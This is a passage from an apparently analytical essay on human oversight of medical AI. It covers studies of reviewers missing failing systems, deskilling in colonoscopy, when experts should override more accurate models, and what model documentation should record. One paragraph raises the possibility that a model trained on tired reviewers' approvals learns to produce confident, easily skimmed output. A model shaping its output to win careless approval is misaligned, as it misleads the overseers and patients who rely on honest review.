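The mammogram suggestions were occasionally wrong, but a model can also get steadily worse, for example because the hospital's patients or equipment have changed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a decline. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

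Everyone first read a description of the AI system, in effect a very short model card, that covered its training data and reported an accuracy of 96%. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations themselves to control the number of errors. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

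The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. They still corrected many errors, but few realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

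Correcting individual errors and noticing that the system has changed are therefore separate abilities. The hospital's cycle needs both, because a radiologist who overrides five bad recommendations won't warn anyone if she thinks they are unrelated.

The trial also tested a form of cognitive forcing, a popular remedy that makes people think about a case before they accept an answer. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this to protect participants from anchoring, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who judged first were right only 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

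Their unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so some participants must have reached the right answer and then abandoned it. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the growing disagreement, perhaps because they had read that the system was 96% accurate. A hospital's model card could have the same effect if it lists a good test result from before the model began to fail.

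Real models may fail more gradually than this one did, and physicians can usually examine the patient as well as listen to a recording. The trial also can't show whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures did more damage in the last block. It gives good reason to doubt that judging first is enough, but the finding that judging first made things worse in the last block comes from ten recordings and 24 people in each group. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had earlier found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, so the evidence for this remedy is mixed.

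Judging first could still be useful to the hospital, even if it doesn't help the person doing it. Suppose a radiologist alone is right about 80% of scans, the model is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26% of the time. If the model's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree about half the time, and anyone with good records of her first answers and the model's can see the change, even if she hasn't noticed it. The trial didn't test this kind of monitoring, but Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can follow many cases at once.

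### When the right answer is already on the page

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, almost entirely ruled out a lack of information as the reason reviewers miss errors, which is the explanation an advocate of knowledge management might give. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw only one right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

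The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own grade. The main measure was how far this grade was from the fair grade, so a teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged was 3 points away.

| Suggested grade | Average distance with the colleague label | Average distance with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
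| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The experiment found extra deference to AI only when the suggestion was too harsh. In that case, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers (the unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%). When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

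Most of the distance was there whichever label the teachers saw. Goulas and colleagues conclude that the teachers anchored strongly on the suggested grade, which would make anchoring a larger problem here than automation bias. But no group graded the same exercise without a suggestion, so it is hard to tell how much of the distance anchoring explains. Some of it may also reflect discretion. Several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a child's family when they grade, so for them a fair grade depends on more than the number of right answers.

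The proposed explanation for the AI effect is less convincing than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as more competent, which is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in both situations. The teachers also answered the questions about competence after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

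The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but a hospital has no reason to assume from this evidence that its most technically confident radiologists will be its best reviewers.

The stakes were low, since each completed survey earned fifty cents for charity and no student received the grade. But the experiment shows that people can leave an error partly uncorrected even when they have everything they need to find it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the teachers had epistemic access and causal power. More documentation about the grader would not have helped them determine which answers were right.

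### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Neither experiment lasted long enough to test for deskilling. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

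At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

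This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

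In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, a lower rate than without it in the first period, though the difference was not statistically significant. Reliance on the AI may have made them less attentive even when it was on, but the results would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

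If the fall is real, it may reflect a loss of effort or attention more than a loss of ability, in which case it isn't deskilling in the strict sense. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. They say this to rule out ordinary changes over time, but it also counts against the idea that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas within three months.

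The paper drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned that other factors might explain the results. In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues proposed that doctors may shift their attention to other work when a tool reliably takes over one task. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed better studies to establish whether the effect was real.

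One such study followed in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. (Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) Unaided detection did not change significantly between the first phase and the last.

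| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What they had to find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Without AI, before using it | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after starting to use it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

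The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would only partly reassure a hospital that plans to use its model permanently.

The difference may have other causes. AI did not improve detection among the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but they were also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave deskilling as a plausible risk that nobody has firmly established in colonoscopy.

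Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish centres were already doing something close to this. After they introduced AI, 47% of the examinations in the study took place without it, and unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused the fall, alternating between the two was not enough to prevent it. But the study had no comparison group that used AI all the time, so alternating may have prevented a larger fall. Practice with quick feedback on missed growths might also work better than ordinary days without AI.

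### What better records leave unsolved

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and fuller logs are part of the answer to these problems. But a person needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and long use of the system may weaken both. An explanation can also be wrong or become another anchor. If the chest-scan model adds "irregular edge, typical of cancer" to its score, a tired radiologist may find the score more persuasive without checking the edge.

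Poor review can also affect the model. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may treat approval as a sign of success. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so a model trained on her approvals may produce more of it, which makes careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. It is still a serious concern for the hospital's cycle because the hospital may use the radiologists' decisions as training data. If a radiologist signs a wrong letter without opening the scan, the software records that an expert agreed with the model.

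Records can't show whether the hospital should have relied on human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

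Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the decision. Under this standard, the hospital would have to test whether its radiologists catch the model's errors before it promises patients that they will. The standard is demanding, and the heart-sound trial suggests that a sensible-looking procedure could fail it.

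The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The permanent human review that KMWorld recommends could put a radiologist in this position, and careful record-keeping could make it worse. After a missed cancer, the hospital would have a log with her name beside the letter and proof that she had opened the model card, but it might have no record that she had 90 other scans to read that day. A fair log would have to record her working conditions as well as her decisions.

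### Friction, rest and practice

Mitchell and colleagues want designers and employers to treat the reviewer's attention as limited and in need of protection. They recommend combining several measures because they doubt that any one would be enough. They don't conclude that organisations should abandon human review.

Some of these measures deliberately slow the radiologist down. Besides making her judge each case first, the software could let her decide whether to see the model's answer, or ask her at important moments what evidence would change her mind. Other measures reduce the number of decisions she makes. A machine can check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether the name on the letter matches the name on the scan, and she can review related cases together instead of approving them one at a time.

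The rest concern how the hospital organizes her work. It could enforce breaks, share long or high-risk reviews among several people, and drop targets that reward her for clearing more scans. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

Of these proposals, judging first is the most directly tested here, with mixed results. The Polish study offers only indirect evidence on rotation and practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the other measures themselves and call for research to design and evaluate them. They also acknowledge that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, which could make those designs hard to keep in use.

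They suggest watching for signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, for example by planting known errors among her cases. The hospital could also check whether she spends less and less time on each scan while approving the same share of letters. But this is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge her performance instead of protecting her attention. People also learn to satisfy a measure once they know about it. A radiologist who knows that the software times her could leave each scan open for thirty seconds without examining it.

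## The case that the model should decide where it is more accurate

All of these measures assume that the hospital wants a radiologist to judge every scan. Other critics argue that if the model is right more often than the radiologist, her changes will probably add more mistakes than they remove, so the hospital should let the model decide.

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the classic version of this argument in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinicians' judgment with fixed formulas for combining evidence to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In almost all of the about 20 studies available by then, the formula did at least as well as the clinician, even though many of the formulas were crude.

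Later research agreed. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a preface from 1996 in which Meehl cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. (The formula didn't win all the others, because some were ties.)

Clinicians sometimes object that a formula describes groups and can't tell them about an individual patient. The usual reply is that a hospital makes thousands of these decisions and will make fewer mistakes if it always chooses the option with the better odds. A retrospective on Meehl's work, also titled *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, praises his defence of this point and concludes that his early verdict has held up extremely well.

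Meehl did allow an exception for cases where the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In radiology, the "broken leg" might be a metal clip from last month's operation, which the model marks as a suspicious spot.

Experts can easily overuse this exception. When a decision has only two options, overriding the model helps only if the model is wrong. If the model is right on 90% of scans and the radiologist overrides it at random, nine out of ten overrides will be mistakes. To improve accuracy, she has to choose cases where the model is wrong more than half the time. A surgical clip probably meets that standard, but a vague feeling that a shadow looks harmless may not. On this argument, experts who are free to adjust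 a good formula will usually make its decisions less accurate.

But studies that compare clinicians with formulas can't show directly what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and is allowed to change it. Researchers have to test the two together to learn that.

### What happens on average when people work with AI

Hundreds of experiments have now done this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. The agents search for papers, select those that qualify and extract the results. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

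Vaccaro and colleagues measure each difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. This can put experiments that measured different things on one scale. They used the same measure in an earlier meta-analysis, published in 2024.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
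| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (*g*) of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone. People clearly do better with AI than alone, but on average there is no synergy, because the better of the two, person or AI, would have outperformed the pair by working alone.

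An organisation that only compares its experts with and without the tool could easily miss the second result. It will probably find that the tool helps, but never learn that the tool would have done better without the experts. Most researchers leave out this comparison too. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, and those 54 supplied 171 of the results.

In some experiments the person did better than the AI, so the negative average doesn't mean that the AI should always decide. In those cases it would be sensible to let the person decide without the AI. Choosing the winner after seeing the scores also makes the benchmark slightly harder to beat, because some of the winner's lead may be luck. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20.

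The 2026 analysis would also have excluded the hospital's chest-scan model, because it classifies images and doesn't generate anything. The 2024 analysis is closer to this case and found the same pattern. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 numbers mostly describe simple systems from before today's language models, so each analysis covers a gap in the other.

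In the experiments, the gain over the person alone was larger when the AI performed better than the person, as one would expect, since people can learn more from a better adviser. The gain was also larger when the AI explained its output, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link between explanations and synergy. When the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, the pair did better against both benchmarks.

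That last result is weak evidence for a hospital deciding how to split up its work. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so the link between divided work and synergy (p = 0.031) could be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways that explain the link.

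The results also vary widely around the averages. More than 90% of that variation seems to reflect real differences between the experiments, so an average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results don't show how working with AI for months or years affects people's skills.

### When an expert can improve on a better model

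In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out what a pair would have to do to achieve synergy, which an average of −0.35 does not show. They count cases by whether the expert's first judgement, the model and the final decision were each right, and call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns.

Suppose the final decision follows the expert and the model whenever they agree. Then only their disagreements matter, and with two possible answers, a disagreement can end in four ways.

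| | The final decision follows the expert | The final decision follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right, model wrong | Corrective override | Harmful switch |
| Expert wrong, model right | Harmful override | Helpful switch |

("Switch" is a label added here for a case in which the expert gives up her first answer.)

Start with all the cases the model gets right by itself. Each corrective override adds one correct decision to that total, and each harmful override removes one. Switches change nothing, because they leave the model's answer in place. Therefore:

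*pair's correct decisions − model's correct decisions = corrective overrides − harmful overrides*

Starting from the expert's own correct answers gives the matching result:

*pair's correct decisions − expert's correct decisions = helpful switches − harmful switches*

The pair beats the model only if corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones, and it beats the expert only if helpful switches outnumber harmful ones. Synergy requires both, but if the model is better than the expert, the first condition is enough, because a pair that beats the model also beats the expert.

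Suppose our radiologist and her model judge 1,000 scans. The model is right about 900, and she is right about 800 on her own. Both are wrong about 40, so only she is right about 60 and only the model is right about 160. She makes 25 of the 60 possible corrective overrides and 30 of the 160 possible harmful ones.

| Radiologist's first judgement | Model | Scans | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
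| Right | Right | 740 | 740 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 130 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 895 |

The pair is right about 895 scans, 95 more than the radiologist alone and five fewer than the model alone. These differences go in the same directions as Vaccaro and colleagues' two averages.

The radiologist can tell to some extent when the model is wrong. When she disagrees with it, she overrides it 42% of the time if it is wrong and 19% of the time if it is right. But she has 160 chances to make a harmful override and only 60 to make a corrective one. To correct as many errors as she introduces, she would need to be about 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and she is only 2.2 times as likely.

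Better information could help here. If a note about the model's weaknesses prevented six of her harmful overrides and none of her corrective ones, the pair would beat the model by one scan. If she resolved every disagreement correctly, they would be right on 960 scans. They would still get the other 40 wrong, because she and the model agree on the wrong answer and so have no reason to look again.

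The overlap between their mistakes also matters. Suppose they were both wrong about only 20 scans, with the same accuracy as before. She would then have 80 errors to correct and 180 chances to do harm. At the same rates, she would make about 33 corrective overrides and 34 harmful ones, and the pair would be almost as accurate as the model alone. A model that makes different mistakes from the radiologist's can therefore be more useful to her than one that makes the same mistakes slightly less often.

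### Seven clinical cases

Campagner and colleagues applied their method to data from seven clinical cases. In each one, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
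| Risk of bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on x-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the first four of the seven cases, the AI was better than the doctors and harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones, so the doctors and AI together did worse than the AI alone. In the three cases with synergy, the doctors were already slightly better than the AI. This fits the argument for automation fairly well, since none of the seven shows doctors improving on a model that was more accurate than they were.

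Campagner and colleagues call this problem the "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger model can suppress people's involvement, so that they stop correcting its mistakes. Their own counts point to a different explanation. In the four cases without synergy, doctors who had the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong, a higher rate than in two of the three cases with synergy. But when the AI was right, the same doctors kept their own wrong answers 59% to 84% of the time.

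They mostly stuck to their first opinion, right or wrong. In the colon study, by contrast, doctors kept their wrong answers only 23% of the time. They also gave up more of their right answers, but still gained much more accuracy than they lost. Critics of human review usually worry about the opposite mistake, automation bias. A hospital that tries to prevent one of these mistakes could make the other more common.

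Having to commit to an answer first may have made these doctors stubborn. A stronger model is also harder to improve on, even if people's behaviour doesn't change, because it leaves them fewer errors to correct and more chances to make things worse.

Real doctors sometimes change their answer even when the AI agrees with it, which the simple rule doesn't account for. In the colitis study, they changed a wrong answer that the AI shared to the right one 52 times, and changed a right answer that the AI shared to a wrong one only 15 times. More than half of the small advantage that doctors with the AI had over doctors alone came from these cases. Campagner and colleagues therefore also prove a general version of the condition, which weighs the gains from resolving disagreements against any loss from abandoning answers that the doctor and the AI both had right.

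The seven cases illustrate the theory but don't test it under controlled conditions. Five used simulated AI, whose answers researchers had set. The most impressive result, on spinal fractures, comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If sharing every case wastes some of the model's accuracy, the hospital could give each case to whoever is likely to do better. Learning to defer is a way of training a system to make that choice. Campagner and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues with one of the founding papers. In its usual form, the system has a model that classifies cases and a switch that either accepts the model's answer or passes the case to a person. Developers choose the switch, and often train the model along with it, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

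*(1 − r) × cost of the model's mistakes + r × (cost of the expert's mistakes + cost of her time)*

Here *r* is 1 if the expert decides the case and 0 if the model does. The expert should get a case only when preventing the mistakes she is likely to catch is worth more than her time. The model's uncertainty alone isn't a good enough reason to give her a case, because she may find the same scans even harder.

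In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose the switch can pick out 200 difficult ones, of which the model gets 120 right and the radiologist gets 150 right. She decides those without seeing the model's answers, and the model decides the other 800 and gets 780 right. Together they get 930 right, which is more than either the model alone or the shared arrangement, and she reads a fifth of the scans.

This would relieve several problems that critics of human review describe, because she would have fewer letters to approve and more reason to concentrate on each. But no one would have a chance to stop the 20 errors among the other 800 scans before they reached patients. She would also lose practice at ordinary scans, the problem Bainbridge described, so the developers would need fresh records of her unaided decisions to keep the switch up to date.

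### What radiologists do with a better model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists would do better working with an AI on the same cases or dividing the cases with it. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest x-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each x-ray either alone or with the AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had no access to the history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

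The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Having the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. Such information is a milder and more common version of Meehl's broken leg. An ideal combination of their assessments with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

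The flat average concealed gains and losses. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. A person who used the information perfectly would never do worse for having it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that could explain the harm. They described each radiologist's new opinion with an equation:

*log odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without the AI*

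The odds of a disease are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and taking the logarithm of the odds lets separate pieces of evidence be added together. Ideally, *b* and *d* would both be 1. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. If a radiologist put the chance of a disease at 50%, and independent evidence from the AI should have raised it to 90%, a *b* of 0.26 would raise it only to about 64%.

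Giving the AI's evidence too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because her estimate would still move in the right direction. The second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of her own when both came from the same x-ray. Suppose she has already noticed a faint shadow and allowed for it. The AI detects the same shadow and reports a 30% chance of disease. That is higher than the disease's usual rate, so she may take it as new evidence of disease and raise her estimate, which counts the shadow twice.

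When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average. Someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues had told the radiologists that the AI uses only the x-ray, which a model card could also do, and had shown them 50 examples of its output. This was evidently not enough for the radiologists to work out how much of the AI's evidence they had already seen.

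Agarwal and colleagues then asked how a hospital should assign patients. For each possible AI estimate, they considered leaving the decision to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who could see the estimate. They chose the option that minimised:

*m × V + C*

*V* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, *m* is the dollar cost of one missed diagnosis, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. This objective resembles the one for learning to defer, but it distinguishes a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate from one who doesn't. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, there would be no reason to hide a free estimate.

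Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This implies that when the AI's estimate is uncertain and a case goes to a radiologist, the hospital may do best not to show her the estimate. The researchers also calculate that if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence properly, many more patients should go to radiologists with AI assistance.

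These conclusions depend on what counts as a correct diagnosis. No definitive test exists for many of the diseases, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the answers. A disease counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. A radiologist who spotted something the specialists missed would have counted as wrong. But the results held up under several other standards, including one that kept only cases where the specialists' average was clear.

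The participants also had only a short introduction to the AI, whereas a hospital's own radiologists would have months of experience with it. And 48% of the participants did improve with its help. If a hospital knew which of its radiologists would improve, it could use a different arrangement for them, but according to later research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict who will benefit.

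### What a count of correct answers leaves out

The case for letting the model decide is strongest when the hospital knows that the model is more accurate than its own radiologists at their normal work. That can be hard to establish. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were unusually hard, the physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them search for information or consult colleagues. The study also came from the company that built the system. Such a result may be impressive, but it isn't enough to justify replacing a hospital's specialists with the AI.

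Even a fair comparison counts all mistakes equally. In the example of 1,000 scans, the pair made five more mistakes than the model. If the radiologist's 25 corrective overrides caught cancers the model had missed and her 30 harmful ones led to unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would probably prefer the pair. An advocate of automation can accept this and ask the hospital to give missed cancers more weight, as Agarwal and colleagues' calculation does with *m*.

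Goals that nobody has recorded are harder to weight. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy captures only part of a decision's value, and that the people involved may disagree about the goal or change it along the way. A radiologist might decide not to recall a very frail patient because the tests would do more harm than a slow-growing cancer. If the recorded label is "cancer present", her decision counts as a harmful override, even though it may be what the patient wants.

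This is a good reason to involve her in such cases, but it does not justify overrides in general. She could defend any mistake by claiming she had a goal that wasn't recorded, and the hospital could not check. To separate her diagnosis from her advice, the hospital could ask her to record that she agrees with the model about the cancer but advises against the recall.

A stronger objection is that conditions may change, since the model's 90% accuracy comes from past cases. Suppose a new scanner reduces its accuracy to 80%, the model and the radiologist are now both wrong on 60 scans, and she overrides it at the same rates as before. She would make about 58 corrective overrides and 26 harmful ones, so the pair would be right on about 832 scans, compared with 800 for the model alone. That protection might justify the five correct decisions the hospital loses through her overrides in normal times.

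The calculation assumes that she keeps overriding sensibly as the model gets worse. In the heart-sound trial, physicians corrected many of the failing system's errors, but few noticed that it was failing. A system that learns to defer may be confidently wrong about the new images and so never send them to her. The hospital could have her read a random sample of the scans that the model decides, without seeing its answers. This would provide some independent check on the model without requiring her to approve every letter.

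Turchi and colleagues also worry about accountability, because it is hard to trace who contributed what when a person and an AI decide together. This seems a better argument for dividing cases between them than for deciding cases jointly. If either the model or the radiologist decides each case, the record shows which one did. The hospital can then answer for the model's decisions, and the radiologist for her own. Patients may still want a person to explain or reconsider a diagnosis, but the radiologist could do that on request for cases the model had decided.

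## Does documenting a model's assumptions change what experts decide?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI used only the x-ray, but they still counted the x-ray evidence twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's prediction. So anyone who defends documentation as a way to keep experts in control has to show that it changes their decisions.

Documentation can affect three people. The developer who writes it may notice a gap in the training data and fix it. The hospital manager who reads it may buy a different model. The radiologist reading a patient's scan may realise that the model's score is unreliable for this patient and override it.

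Developers, buyers and experts can all use a model's documentation, but evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others. If a model card persuades a hospital not to buy a bad model, patients benefit, but the hospital's radiologists are no better at catching the mistakes of the model it buys instead. Most of the research concerns developers, some concerns people who choose between models, and very little concerns experts who decide cases.

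### What a usable record contains

Two forms of documentation have become standard. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe what a dataset contains, how it was collected and who maintains it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, which do something similar for a trained model. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine sections of the original model card proposal, which include the intended use, the training data and separate test results for different groups of people.

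Much of this is meant for someone deciding whether to adopt a model. A radiologist deciding about one patient needs something shorter, which we can call an assumption record. It needs at least five entries:

- The population: which patients and which equipment the data came from.
- The label: what "cancer" meant in the training data, and who decided.
- Missing inputs: what a radiologist can look up but the model never sees.
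- Failure conditions: the kinds of scan on which the model tends to be wrong, with numbers.
- The last check: when somebody last tested the model, and on which scans.

A clinician can compare each entry in a model's documentation with the patient in front of her if the entry is specific. Bhat and colleagues found one card that described its model only as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a type of language model). A reader could guess that it works on Dutch text, but not whether it works on social media posts as well as news. The card for Nvidia's PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, is much more specific. It lists conditions that anyone can check for in a picture: the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden, or in dark images.

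The date matters because a good result may no longer hold once conditions change, as happened with the 96% accuracy in the heart-sound trial. The physicians couldn't have learned from a date that the system was failing, but they would at least have known how old the accuracy figure was.

### What the label stands for

The label is probably the easiest of the five to overlook because it looks like a fact. A model learns to predict whatever its developers recorded as the right answer, which may not be what its users care about.

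Hospitals and insurers across the United States used an algorithm to find patients who needed intensive care management, and its developers used the cost of a patient's healthcare as a measure of medical need (California Department of Justice, 2026). Black patients tend to have less access to care, so less money is spent on them when they are equally ill, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, found that the algorithm predicted costs quite well. A model card that reported only its accuracy would therefore have looked reassuring. If the card had also listed the assumption that cost reflects need, it might have alerted a doctor to the problem.

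Labels can be doubtful even when they come from experts. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when they tried it in practice. The managers gradually realised that the labels were much less certain than the accuracy figures implied. The labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not how experts deal with uncertainty in practice. A radiologist who would have checked an earlier scan before deciding has good reason not to accept a label assigned from a single image.

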